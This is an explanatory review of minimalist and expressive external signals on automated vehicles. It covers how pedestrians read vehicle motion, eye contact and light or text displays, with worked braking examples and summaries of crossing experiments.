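# Minimalist and Expressive External Signals on Automated Vehicles

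## What separates a minimalist external signal from an expressive one?

An external signal, or external human-machine interface (eHMI), is any light, display, projection or sound added to an automated vehicle to inform people outside it. An automated vehicle does all the driving, at least for part of a trip, while nobody needs to watch the road. The person in the driver's seat may be reading or asleep, or the seat may be empty, so pedestrians lose the nods, waves and eye contact that sometimes settle who goes first. Since the early 2010s, carmakers and universities have proposed external signals to replace these cues, and the proposals differ greatly in how much they convey. A minimalist design gives the least information its designers think sufficient, such as one light to show that the vehicle is driving itself or that it is yielding (slowing or stopping to let another road user go first).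 An expressive design gives detailed information, instructions or social cues through text, symbols, faces, projections or several channels at once.

A pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing with no traffic lights when an automated car with an empty driver's seat approaches and begins to brake. If the car has no external signal, the pedestrian can judge only by its speed, distance, braking and likely stopping point. Suppose the car brakes in exactly the same way but has a light band, a strip of lamps below the windscreen that sweeps from side to side while the car yields. The band confirms what the braking suggests, perhaps before the braking is easy to see, but only for someone who has learnt what the sweep means. That person still has to work out whether crossing is safe. If a display reading "Walk" replaces the band and the braking stays the same, anyone who reads English can understand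 the signal without being taught it. But "Walk" is about the pedestrian's next step, and the car's system may not have detected a cyclist coming up in the next lane. A second pedestrian on the opposite kerb may also think the word applies to them.

### What a signal can convey, and in what form

A signal's richness depends partly on what it communicates. Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues (2019), in *Designing the interaction of automated vehicles with other traffic participants*, reviewed how people already coordinate in traffic and derived four types of information that an automated vehicle might need to supply. Driving mode is whether the vehicle is driverless, or under automated or manual control. Next manoeuvres are what it is about to do, such as stop, turn or pull away. Perception is whether it has detected the people around it, which a driver's glance normally reveals. Cooperation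 is its ability to coordinate directly with another person, for instance by offering to let a pedestrian go first.

Schieben and colleagues concluded that designers should always consider information about manoeuvres and decide on the other three types case by case. Road users have not ranked the types consistently. In CityMobil2, a European project that ran small driverless shuttles in several cities, 664 people who had encountered the shuttles rated confirmation of detection as important, and cared more about whether a shuttle was stopping, turning or starting than about its current speed. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, Rouchitsas and Alm (2019) cite live demonstrations in which people ranked being detected above knowing the vehicle's intentions, but also a parking-garage experiment in which participants ranked them the other way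 round. The settings may explain the difference, since people sharing a space with a demonstration vehicle mostly want to know that it has noticed them, while someone about to cross in front of an approaching car wants to know whether it will stop.

What a signal needs to convey partly determines its form. Schieben and colleagues suggest lights for driving mode and manoeuvres, and text or icons for addressing a particular person or giving advice. They divide sound in the same way, with generic sounds for the first group and spoken words for the second. Some information needs no added device. A marked lane shows where a shuttle will go, and the bubble-shaped body of Google's early test car made it easy to recognise as automated. A strip of lamps can therefore be enough to convey only mode and yielding, but a designer who wants the vehicle to make offers will soon need words, symbols or a voice.

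*Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) reviews 70 concepts from research papers, patents, company showcases and informal proposals dating from before June 2019. It classifies each concept on 18 dimensions, including the senses it used, its message, its placement and whether anyone had evaluated it. Abstract lights or shapes appeared in 48 of the 70 concepts, symbols in 20, text in 16 and human-like features in 10. Sound appeared in 20. The most common pattern was a plain light bar, which 25 concepts used.

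Fifty of these 70 concepts relied on a single sense, almost always sight, but only eight were limited to a single message. Nineteen had three messages, and one, from the American start-up Drive.ai, had 20. So a design that uses only one sense can still leave pedestrians with quite a lot to learn.

The remaining dimension is whether the message describes what the vehicle is doing or will do (called allocentric in the literature) or tells the other person what to do (egocentric). In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment on multi-lane streets, the allocentric messages were "Driving" and "Braking" and the egocentric ones were "Walk" and "Stop". This dimension is separate from the choice between words and lights, since "Braking" is text but not an instruction. A pictogram can also instruct without words. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2022)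 placed a red pedestrian figure on the grille while the car was driving and an amber square with a black hand while it slowed. Once the car had stopped, a green figure appeared with the French for "Please Cross", and lights drew a crosswalk on the road.

People often prefer instructions. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a 2023 review, attributes this to low ambiguity and to egocentric bias. People interpret a message about themselves more easily because switching to the vehicle's perspective takes time and effort. However, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the conclusions of 55 reviews and taxonomies and found a consensus for vehicle-centred messages. The main objection to instructions, which Rouchitsas and Alm also raise, is that several pedestrians may see the same message when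 different actions are right for each of them, so even a clear "Walk" can reach someone who should wait.

The distinction is less firm in practice than in theory. Dey and colleagues point out that a pedestrian may take a signal of yielding as an invitation to cross, especially when the signal is an abstract light, so they counted a message as advice only if it had an obvious instructive element. By this rule, 29% of their 70 concepts gave advice or instructions, usually alongside something else, and only seven gave only advice. However, people do not always read lights as commands. In an online survey that Rouchitsas and Alm describe, participants watched videos of a light strip with five states, such as "slowing down" and "waiting". They clearly understood that the strip showed the vehicle's intention, but they confused "planning to go" with "waiting".

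### Five designs on these dimensions

Five designs from 2015 to 2018 show how the dimensions combine.

| Design | Information | Form | Senses | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVIP light strip | Driving mode, about to yield, about to start | Light | Sight | Vehicle-centred |
| Semcon Smiling Car | Yielding to a detected pedestrian | Face (smile) | Sight | Vehicle-centred, with "safe to cross" implied |
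| Jaguar Land Rover eyes | Detection, yielding | Face (eyes) | Sight | Vehicle-centred |
| Drive.ai van | Driving mode, manoeuvres, offer to wait | Text and symbols | Sight | Mostly vehicle-centred, partly advice |
| Mercedes-Benz F 015 | All four of Schieben's types | Light, text, projection, sound, speech | Sight and hearing | Both |

AVIP (Autonomous Vehicle Interaction Principle), from a Swedish research project, is the clearest minimalist case. It uses a light strip at the top of the windscreen. According to Rouchitsas and Alm, a lit middle section means the car is in automated mode, the light spreads outwards to fill the strip when the car is about to yield, and it shrinks back to the middle when the car is about to drive off.

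The F 015, a concept car that Mercedes-Benz presented in January 2015, is at the expressive end. According to the design-award organisation Red Dot, it had blue lights for automated driving and white ones for manual driving, a rear display for short messages to traffic behind, and a light that moved across the front or rear to follow a pedestrian there. It could also project a crosswalk onto the road by laser. SlashGear's *Mercedes-Benz F 015 Self-Driving Car In-Depth* adds that a recorded voice said "please go ahead" when the crosswalk appeared, and that the projector could mark where the slowing car would stop.

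The other three are harder to classify. The Swedish engineering firm Semcon built its Smiling Car in 2016 after a survey in which, according to Autocar, eight out of ten pedestrians said they look for eye contact with drivers before crossing. A display in the grille shows a smile when the car gives way. The smile counts as expressive because it is a social signal, but with only one state it carries less information than the AVIP strip, which has three. An experiment comparing a smile with a light bar therefore mainly tests the form of the signal and cannot show whether more information helps.

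Jaguar Land Rover's eyes are similar. They turn towards a pedestrian to acknowledge that person and signal that the vehicle will yield. Their human-like form shows precisely who the vehicle has detected, but Dey and colleagues note that designs with eyes can typically address only one road user at a time.

Drive.ai's vans in Frisco, Texas, had four outside screens. SecureWorld lists the messages as "Waiting", "Going", "Entering / Exiting" and "Waiting for You to Cross", and describes the last as a statement of the van's intentions. Under the rules of Dey and colleagues, the same message counts as advice, because the vehicle's next action depends on what the pedestrian does. A pedestrian at the kerb could reasonably read it either way.

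### How the two positions arose

The earliest known patent in the field, Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), filed in December 2013, does not specify how much information a pedestrian needs, so it leaves open the choice between minimalist and expressive signals. It describes a self-driving vehicle that detects a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross, decides whether to stop, slow down or yield, and then signals what it is doing or going to do. The signal could come from a physical signalling device, an electronic sign, lights or a speaker. This breadth is typical of patents, since companies want to cover whatever they may later build.

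Carmakers took the expressive approach in their concept cars. Mercedes-Benz's press text called the F 015 "a real social partner in traffic" (reprinted in Autoblog.gr, *Mercedes-Benz F 015 Luxury in Motion concept*, 2015). Nissan's IDS concept displayed messages on the windscreen (Carmona, Guindel and colleagues, *eHMI*, 2021). Semcon presented its smile signal as a step towards a global standard as settled as the rules for indicating a lane change. Meanwhile, other groups, including the AVIP team, were testing strips of lamps.

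Tran and colleagues describe a split between two philosophies. Minimalists treat external signals as a supplement to the vehicle's motion and want only what is needed to make its intent clear. Those who favour expressive designs see the signals as essential and want them to be rich, directive or even socially communicative. Each position combines a view on whether signals are needed with a view on how much signalling there should be, but a person can hold one without the other. For example, someone could believe that every automated vehicle must carry a signal and still want it to be a single lamp. Tran and colleagues favour a small common baseline, with richer additions for particular settings.

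The underlying dispute is about what pedestrians lose when a vehicle has no driver. Tran and colleagues summarise both sides, drawing on an earlier review by de Winter and Dodou. Critics of external signals hold that pedestrians already judge a vehicle mainly by its motion, so the driver's absence leaves no gap for a signal to fill, and that displays compete for limited attention. They also warn of overreliance, where pedestrians trust a signal so much that they stop checking whether the vehicle's motion agrees with it. Supporters reply that people want the signals, that a signal can substitute for eye contact and correct misjudgements of motion, and that it can convey information that braking cannot, such as driving mode. If the critics are right about motion, designers should add a small supplement at most, but if pedestrians also depend on being acknowledged, a lamp for driving mode will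 not meet that need.

Researchers have not settled on either minimalist or expressive signals. Tran and colleagues searched the literature in July 2025 and collected 620 publications, 563 of them mainly about external signals. In those 563, they recorded 506 instances of design types. Lights were the most common (163), followed by displays (153), human-like designs (47), sound (44), projection (37), wearable devices (27), roadside equipment (15), designs spanning the whole vehicle system (13) and shape or movement (7). Displays were ahead of lights from 2019 to 2021, lights led from 2022 to 2024, and displays led again in the part of 2025 that the search covered. Human-like designs peaked in 2023.

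These counts of technology do not show how many researchers are minimalists, because a light band can have five states that pedestrians must memorise and a display can show a single word. The counts also reflect what researchers find worth testing, which may not be what works.

### How researchers measure success

Crossing start time is the most common behavioural measure, though experimenters start timing at different moments. Rouchitsas and Alm describe a virtual-reality study that timed participants from the vehicle's full stop to the start of crossing, and a trial with a real vehicle that timed them from when they looked at the display. Tran and colleagues abandoned statistical pooling of results, partly because measures with the same label often differed. An early start is also a good result only if the car is yielding, and is dangerous otherwise.

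Another method measures how safe people feel from moment to moment. In a virtual-reality experiment that Rouchitsas and Alm review, participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. The car carried frontal brake lights, a moving light bar, a smile or the words "WALK" and "DON'T WALK". Participants held the button longer with a signal than without one when the car yielded, but the signals made no difference when it did not. Testing both cases was informative because a signal that made people feel safe in front of every car would have lengthened both times.

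Eye tracking records where people look, which shows whether they notice a signal or overlook something else because of it. Researchers also ask people to rate how well they understood a signal, how much they trusted it and how safe they felt. These ratings are easy to collect but can differ from behaviour. Schieben and colleagues report a test-track study by Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2016) that compared a display of crossing advice, a display of the vehicle's speed and no display. Neither display changed how participants crossed, and they relied mainly on the gap in front of the vehicle. About half of them still said a display would benefit them.

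Studies of these signals vary in setting as much as in what they measure. Of the 20 controlled studies that Rouchitsas and Alm tabulated in 2019, eight used pictures or videos on a monitor, seven used virtual reality and five used physical prototypes. Videos are cheap and safe and give the experimenter full control, but the viewer faces no risk. Virtual reality puts the participant at a simulated kerb as a car approaches. Studies with physical prototypes generally rely on the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden human drives a vehicle that looks driverless. Trials on public streets can collect many encounters, but the experimenter has little control over who encounters the vehicle or what the surrounding traffic does. Ford's vehicle in Arlington, Virginia, covered about 1,800 miles and activated its signals more than 1,650 times, according to Automotive Fleet.

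For years, most proposals were untested. Dey and colleagues found an evaluation for only 20 of their 70 concepts, and each evaluation involved a single automated vehicle and a single road user, usually in daylight and good weather. Researchers have since begun to study busier scenes. Tran and colleagues counted 43 publications on encounters with several pedestrians or several vehicles, all but three from 2021 or later.

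## How much does a vehicle's motion already tell pedestrians?

Pedestrians infer a good deal from a vehicle's speed, distance, braking and position. Researchers call these cues implicit communication, as opposed to explicit communication such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or an external signal. If motion cues are enough for people to cross safely and without much delay, an external signal adds little, whether it is one lamp or a screen of text. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, surveyed the arguments for and against these signals, partly because fellow researchers had told them informally that the signals seemed more like a gimmick than something that would reach real traffic.

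Supporters of external signals argue that the driver's absence leaves a "social interaction void". Carmona and colleagues, for instance, expect the signals to become critical once there are no drivers to gesture. Sceptics reply that there is no void, because pedestrians seldom depend on the driver, and a horn, indicators, brake lights and headlamps are enough for today's cars.

### Gestures and eye contact in ordinary traffic

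For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues sent observers to six crossing places in Leeds, Athens and Munich in late 2017. The crossings had no traffic lights and were on urban roads with a 50 km/h limit. One observer watched a pedestrian while another watched the driver of the approaching vehicle, and they dictated what they saw into a voice recorder. In 701 of the 989 observations, the pedestrian and the vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.

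In these 701 interactions, the observers recorded no horns and only two headlight flashes. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, whereas 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. Whether drivers slowed depended heavily on the place. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians have priority, 73% slowed for the pedestrian, but none did at a spot in the same city where people were jaywalking. So pedestrians also get information from the road. At a zebra crossing they have reason to expect the car to yield, and its braking then confirms this.

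Observers in a pilot could not establish eye contact with certainty, so the team dropped the category "clearly made eye contact" and relied on a questionnaire, which 144 pedestrians answered just after crossing. Of these, 27% said they had used eye contact to signal that they meant to cross, and 27% said the driver had returned it. About half of the respondents in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. In Munich only about 20% said so, but just 14 people answered there. The word "rarely" therefore fits gestures, horns and headlights better than eye contact.

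Lee and colleagues add that explicit communication may be more common on slower roads, at short distances and in deadlocks, where each side waits for the other. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* summarises a 2025 study of American traffic in which Pipkorn and colleagues modelled sequences of movement, gaze and waving. Drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in both directions in 60% of encounters. That figure includes glances and movements, so waving could still be rare, but it suggests that pedestrians and drivers adjust to each other and that pedestrians do more than read the car.

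AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, argue that people who report eye contact are often mistaken, because they could not have seen the driver's eyes. They photographed a car from adult eye height at six distances between 5 and 30 m, in nine lighting conditions, and showed the pictures online to two groups of 180 people. One group was asked whether there was a driver, and answered "I can't see" about 60% of the time at 10 m and 90% at 25 m. The other group was asked where the driver was looking, and could not tell in 60% of cases at 5 m and 91% at 15 m. When people in this group thought they could tell, they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of participants who believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact fell from 79% before the test to 53% after it.

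AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians mostly decide whether to cross from a vehicle's motion alone. At 20 mph (32 km/h), a car 30 m away will arrive in 3.3 seconds, which they consider too short a gap for most people to accept. Anyone who crosses ahead of it must therefore have decided when the car was farther away and the driver was practically invisible. This reasoning works for pedestrians who cross in front of a car that keeps its speed, but it is weaker for those who wait for the car to yield, because they may decide when it is slow and only a few metres away, where some people can see the driver.

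### Cars that appear to have no driver

Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, tested how people react to a car whose driver's seat looks empty. In their Wizard-of-Oz study on the Stanford campus, a driver wore a costume shaped like a car seat, looked out through sheer fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car also had sensors on its roof and front, and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", to make it look self-driving. It had no external signal. Cameras recorded 67 people, 49 at a crosswalk by a car-park exit and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver and 26 believed that it was driving itself.

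Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided the car, by walking around it. Both did so on a day when the car approached faster, stopped later and briefly started again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Other people hesitated when the car restarted, or looked again for a driver. So the lack of a visible driver seems to have mattered mainly when the car's motion was confusing.

Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that people coped well because they already have practice crossing when they cannot see the driver, for example at night. They also distinguish two purposes of eye contact. Pedestrians use it to pressure the driver to stop, which is pointless with an automated system, and to get an acknowledgement, which they may still want from a vehicle with no driver.

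The Stanford trial was a fairly easy test because pedestrians had right of way at the car-park exit and people on a Silicon Valley campus may be unusually familiar with automation. It also included no comparison with a visible driver. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of the same method in everyday traffic. Every pedestrian crossed in front of the car without any explicit signal, and some did not notice that it looked driverless. Moore and colleagues conclude that motion "may suffice" in routine interactions. However, the car in their trial stopped at a crosswalk, which left little doubt about what it would do next.

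Later trials have found modest differences in how people respond to apparently driverless cars and ordinary ones. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) reports a Dutch field study of 130 participants, in which pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met the hidden-driver car. Lee and Domeyer describe two trials from 2025. At a German junction with traffic lights, Harkin and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists started crossing sooner in front of a turning car that looked automated, and turned their heads towards it more often. They did not report feeling less safe, and only 18.7% correctly identified the car as automated. In the Netherlands, Berge and colleagues found that 30% of cyclists noticed the missing driver unprompted, and 98% noticed when prompted. At Stanford, the stickers and sensors may have made the empty seat easier to notice.

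Pedestrians' expectations also seem to matter. Lee and Domeyer report that studies which told participants about automated vehicles in advance tended to find that people treated them differently, while studies that gave no such notice often found no difference. If pedestrians do not know that a car is automated, its automation gives them no reason to miss a driver's acknowledgement. That could change as people learn to recognise these vehicles.

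### What braking reveals, second by second

A vehicle's speed and distance influence when pedestrians decide to cross, according to evidence dating back to 1953 (Terwilliger, Glazer et al., 2019, *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions*). But for a second or more after a yielding car starts to brake, it can look much like one that is not yielding.

Suppose a car approaching at 50 km/h starts to brake 35 m from a pedestrian and stops 7.5 m short. De Winter and Dodou describe a 2019 virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues that used these two distances. If the car brakes evenly, it slows by about 3.5 m/s every second and takes about 4 seconds to stop. One way to judge its approach is by the time gap, which is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian if it kept its current speed (distance divided by speed).

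| Time since braking began | Distance | Speed | Time gap | Time gap if the car never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35 m | 50 km/h | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 1 s | 23 m | 37 km/h | 2.2 s | 1.5 s |
| 2 s | 14 m | 25 km/h | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 3 s | 9 m | 12 km/h | 2.7 s | Car has passed |
| 4 s | 7.5 m | 0 km/h | No limit | Car has passed |

Someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 m wide. A pedestrian who insists on a longer gap than that will stay on the kerb for almost 3 seconds while the car is yielding. Distance is no better a guide at first, because after one second of braking the car is less than 2 m further back than it would otherwise have been. This matters because pedestrians tend to rely more on distance than on time, according to the review of earlier work in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2024).

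How the time gap changes is more informative than its size. The gap is T = D/v, where D is the distance and v the speed. If the car decelerates at a rate b, T changes at a rate of −1 + bD/v². At constant speed, b is zero and the gap shrinks by one second every second. A braking car needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so it will stop short of the pedestrian if bD/v² is greater than one half, that is, if the gap is shrinking by less than half a second per second. In the example, the rate is −0.36 when braking begins, −0.26 after one second and slightly above zero after two.

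A perfect observer could tell almost at once that the car would stop if it kept braking at the same rate. Real pedestrians are less precise, and de Winter and Dodou cite several studies in which people overestimated or underestimated speeds and time gaps. But pedestrians also have other cues: the car's nose dips as it brakes, its engine sound changes, and after two seconds it has lost half its speed. A zebra crossing makes it more likely that the car is braking for the pedestrian.

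In experiments, a vehicle's motion affects pedestrians' crossing decisions more than most of its visible features do. Lyu and colleagues showed 61 young adults videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h, which either kept its speed or braked at 2.78 m/s² and stopped 4 m away. The car appeared with a driver, without one, with text identifying it as automated, with that text and a roof sensor, or with the text, the sensor and a moving signal in place of the driver. Participants' decisions to cross depended mainly on whether the car yielded. The text and roof sensor had no significant effect on these decisions, though participants looked at the car more often and for longer when it had them.

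Relying on motion can still delay pedestrians. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 41% of respondents said that if an automated vehicle had no external signal, they would wait for it to stop before crossing in front of it. About 22% would cross when it slowed down, and another 22% when they were sure it had detected them. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that many people want more certainty than the start of braking gives them.

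### Where motion leaves doubt

Supporters of external signals accept that motion is the main cue, but argue that pedestrians need more when the motion is ambiguous. Slowing, for example, does not show who the car is slowing for. At the Leeds junction, Lee and colleagues found that 30% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian under observation, while 58% slowed for other traffic. A pedestrian who saw only the braking could easily have thought a car was slowing for them when it was slowing for other traffic.

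At low speeds, pedestrians do look at drivers. Uttley, Lee and Madigan (2020), in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, observed 66 interactions between pedestrians and drivers in a British car park. De Winter and Dodou report that pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Drivers tended either to stop or to carry on when the pedestrian looked at them, and were more likely to slow down without stopping when the pedestrian did not. Uttley and colleagues interpreted this slowing as hesitation and suggested that a pedestrian's look prompts the driver to decide.

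The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes similar evidence from a field experiment at pedestrian crossings, where significantly more drivers stopped when a pedestrian looked them in the eye. But both findings are about the pedestrian's effect on a human driver. They support designing automated systems that detect a waiting pedestrian and respond decisively, but they are weaker evidence on whether the pedestrian needs a signal in return.

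In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022) showed 1,835 people online videos of a small car approaching at about 13 km/h. In 11 of the 13 videos the car yielded, and the driver turned to face the viewer at different moments or not at all. Participants held down a key while they felt safe to cross. Eye contact raised the share pressing the key from 31% to 50%.

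The effect of eye contact depended on what the car was doing. It helped most while the car was slowing down or waiting, when a car is too slow to be an obvious threat but it is not yet clear that it will stop. Eye contact made no difference when the car was too far away for participants to see it, and it did not persuade people to cross in front of a car that was driving off.

The effect may be inflated because the videos used a narrow, zoomed-in view that made the driver easier to see, the job advertisement was titled "Eye contact in traffic", and participants had to say after every video whether the driver had made eye contact. Judging by the photographs in AlAdawy et al., windscreen glare on a real street would often hide the driver's eyes even within this zone.

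Earlier studies that Onkhar and colleagues review also suggest that eye contact affects pedestrians' feelings more than their actions. In a 2021 Wizard-of-Oz study with 65 participants, Faas and colleagues found that pedestrians felt safer with a driver who made eye contact than with one reading a newspaper, but did not start crossing at significantly different times. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in when 24 pedestrians decided to cross in front of attentive and distracted drivers. Giving people the acknowledgement they miss may therefore be worthwhile for their comfort, even if it rarely changes when they cross.

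De Winter and Dodou's more serious evidence comes from crashes. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) analysed 56 European intersection crashes involving 20 pedestrians and 36 cyclists. In 36 of the crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist saw the vehicle but misjudged the situation. Some wrongly assumed the driver had seen them and would adjust, and others mistimed their crossing.

These numbers show that seeing a vehicle is not enough to predict what it will do. They do not measure how often motion misleads people, because the sample contains only crashes. They also do not show that an external signal would have helped. De Winter and Dodou suggest an early signal that the vehicle will turn, and an automated system that detects people reliably and slows down. The second remedy would prevent many of these crashes even if the person still misjudged what the vehicle would do.

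Their other three arguments for external signals do not depend on replacing the driver. An automated vehicle plans its braking in advance, so a signal could announce a stop before the vehicle starts to slow. This is the main argument for a plain light. A signal could also show that the system is driving, which may help if the car is behaving indecisively or if a police officer sees the person in the driver's seat on the phone. Finally, people like having a signal. In the experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, 23 of 28 participants ranked the car without one last of five options.

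The need for external signals on automated vehicles is still disputed. Lee and Domeyer see the primacy of vehicle movement as a key theme of a decade of research, and they consider the need for external signals unclear until there are better measures for evaluating them. In its guidance, including a 2025 document, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes no position on whether vehicles need them.

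### Making the motion itself clearer

Engineers could also make a vehicle's motion easier to read instead of adding a signal, most simply by making it brake earlier. If the car in the example began braking at 60 m and still stopped 7.5 m short, it would need to decelerate at only about 1.8 m/s², and the time gap would never fall below 2.8 seconds. The pedestrian would have time to cross the near lane even before being sure that the car would stop. The car would reach its stopping point 1.8 seconds later than before, but it might not have to stop at all if the pedestrian set off promptly. According to Lyu and colleagues' review, pedestrians feel comfortable and start crossing quickly when a vehicle slows early and brakes lightly, whereas harsh braking makes them avoid the vehicle.

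More elaborate manoeuvres have had less effect. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019), 22 participants met a simulated vehicle that approached on different trajectories. They crossed in front of it in about 82% of 263 attempts, and four attempts ended in a collision. Lee and Domeyer also describe a 2024 driving-simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, in which an automated vehicle slowed down in brief "nudges" to signal its intention to a driver who wanted to overtake. The nudges did not affect which gaps drivers accepted or how fast they responded, possibly because people could not perceive them in the simulator.

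A sideways shift has some basis in how people drive. When Yang and colleagues (2024) linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator, drivers moved towards the pedestrian when yielding and away when not yielding. Sripada and colleagues (2021) tested the same cue on 1,104 people using animated clips of an approaching car. De Winter and Dodou report that a shift towards the viewer made these participants more likely to think the car would stop, but the effect was small and few seemed to understand the movement. Many thought the car was avoiding them, or that a driver or the hardware had made an error.

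Creeping forward, which human drivers do when they want to go first, can also confuse pedestrians, who may wonder whether a driver has made a mistake or a computer is imitating one. De Winter and Dodou conclude that motion designed as a message may need standardisation and training, just as lights and displays do.

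## What does a plain light add to the vehicle's motion?

A plain light can signal a stop before the vehicle begins to slow, or it can come on when braking begins. These uses need different triggers, and the trigger determines what a pedestrian can safely conclude from the light.

A front brake lamp has the simpler trigger. *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross* (Eisele and Petzoldt, 2023) describes a lamp on the grille that turns on when the vehicle starts to decelerate and turns off when the deceleration ends. Inventors patented similar ideas in 1924 and 1925. The lamp needs no information about the vehicle's surroundings, and its message that the vehicle is slowing down is true for everyone who sees it, including other drivers. However, it doesn't show whether the car is braking for a pedestrian or a parked van, or whether the car will stop. If the lamp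 is strictly tied to deceleration, it also turns off once the car is standing still, which is when many pedestrians start to cross.

A yielding light depends on more of the automated system. Before the light can change, the vehicle has to detect the pedestrian, predict that they want to cross and decide to yield. In the design tested in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a band on the bumper glows steadily while the car drives itself and sweeps inwards when it brakes to yield. Once the car has stopped, it projects a zebra crossing onto the road. Engineers could make such a band change before the car brakes, which a brake lamp cannot do.

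To understand either light, a pedestrian has to know that it is a signal and which state goes with stopping. The direction of movement is little help, because inward movement means yielding in the 2024 design but means that the car is about to drive off on the Swedish AVIP strip. Someone who had learnt the 2024 design could step out in front of an AVIP car that was about to move. Neither convention seems more natural than the other. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dey and colleagues asked 400 people online about inward, outward and alternating sweeps and found no significant difference in how intuitive they were.

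### Signalling before the car brakes

De Clercq and colleagues (2019) varied the timing of a signal separately from the timing of the braking, so their experiment shows the effect of early notice. Their 28 participants, whose average age was about 25, wore virtual-reality headsets and stood at the kerb of a two-lane city road with no zebra crossing. They held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Each participant met about 340 vehicles in half an hour, all coming round a corner about 90 m away at 50 km/h. Most drove straight past, but 45 started to brake 35 m from the participant, stopped 7.5 m away and waited for 3.5 seconds before driving off.

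Each car had one of four signals on the front, or none. Two were plain lights: front brake lamps that changed from green to light cyan, and a bar of light that ran repeatedly from left to right. The others were a smile and the word "WALK". The signal changed only on yielding cars, when they were 50, 35 or 20 m away. The researchers also used three sizes of vehicle, but size had only a small effect.

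At 50 km/h, a signal given at 50 m came about 1.1 seconds before the car began braking at 35 m. The 20 m signal came about 1.3 seconds after braking began, when the car had slowed to about 34 km/h. The table gives the share of time participants felt safe during the 8.4 seconds from when a yielding car was 50 m away until it drove off again. The figures for the three timings are averages across all four signals.

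| Signal changes at | Timing | Time felt safe | In seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.1 s before braking | 79.3% | 6.7 |
| 35 m | As braking begins | 75.8% | 6.4 |
| 20 m | 1.3 s after braking begins | 69.5% | 5.9 |
| No signal | – | 65.3% | 5.5 |

The gain was largest at 50 m because the car had not yet begun to brake, so participants could not tell from its motion that it would yield. Without a signal, the share of participants who felt safe fell from about half when the car was 50 m away to less than 10% at around 20 m, then rose again as the car visibly came to a stop. With the earliest signal, this dip almost disappeared. When the car was 20 m away, 11 to 20 of the 28 participants were pressing the button if the signal had changed at 50 or 35 m, compared with one to five if it had changed late or there was no signal.

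De Winter and Dodou use this result to argue that a signal can improve on today's traffic instead of just replacing the driver. A signal that switched as braking began scored 10.5 percentage points higher than no signal, and switching it 1.1 seconds earlier added another 3.5. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore required no prediction. One reason the earlier switch added less is that many participants already felt safe when the car was 50 m away, so an early signal could reassure fewer people.

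That is encouraging for the front brake lamp, which could in principle provide most of the gain with a simple switch. However, in a third of the yielding trials, the "brake lamps" in this experiment changed before the car braked, which an ordinary brake lamp would not do. To get the remaining quarter of the gain, the vehicle must signal a stop before beginning it, and the signal may prove false if the situation changes in the next second.

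When cars did not yield, participants felt safe for 18.9% of the approach without a signal and for 16.7% to 20.1% with one. The difference was not significant, so they were not treating a car as safe just because it had lights on the front. When cars did yield, participants felt safe for 74.0% of the approach with the brake lamps and 74.4% with the moving bar, about the same as with the smile and the text over the whole session. Only one of the 28 participants ranked the car without a signal first. But participants never stepped into the road, and the signals were always accurate.

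### Where the light matters most

The value of a light also depends on how the car approaches. Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, combined messages from an external signal with different driving behaviours to see whether pedestrians relied on the signal or the driving. The signal was most persuasive at intermediate speeds, when the car was too slow to be an obvious threat but still fast enough for pedestrians to doubt that it would stop. At higher speeds, the threat influences pedestrians more than the light does, and when the car has almost stopped, its motion is convincing enough. Onkhar and colleagues found that a driver's eye contact helped in roughly the same intermediate range.

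Dey and colleagues define this range by what pedestrians perceive, so turning it into fixed speeds would be risky. In the experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, participants were most doubtful when the car was about 20 m away and travelling at about 34 km/h, but that speed would be different for a car that braked earlier or more gently. In the study by Dey and colleagues, participants relied on the car's motion when it contradicted the signal. Other experiments have found that people are less cautious after many encounters with an accurate light signal.

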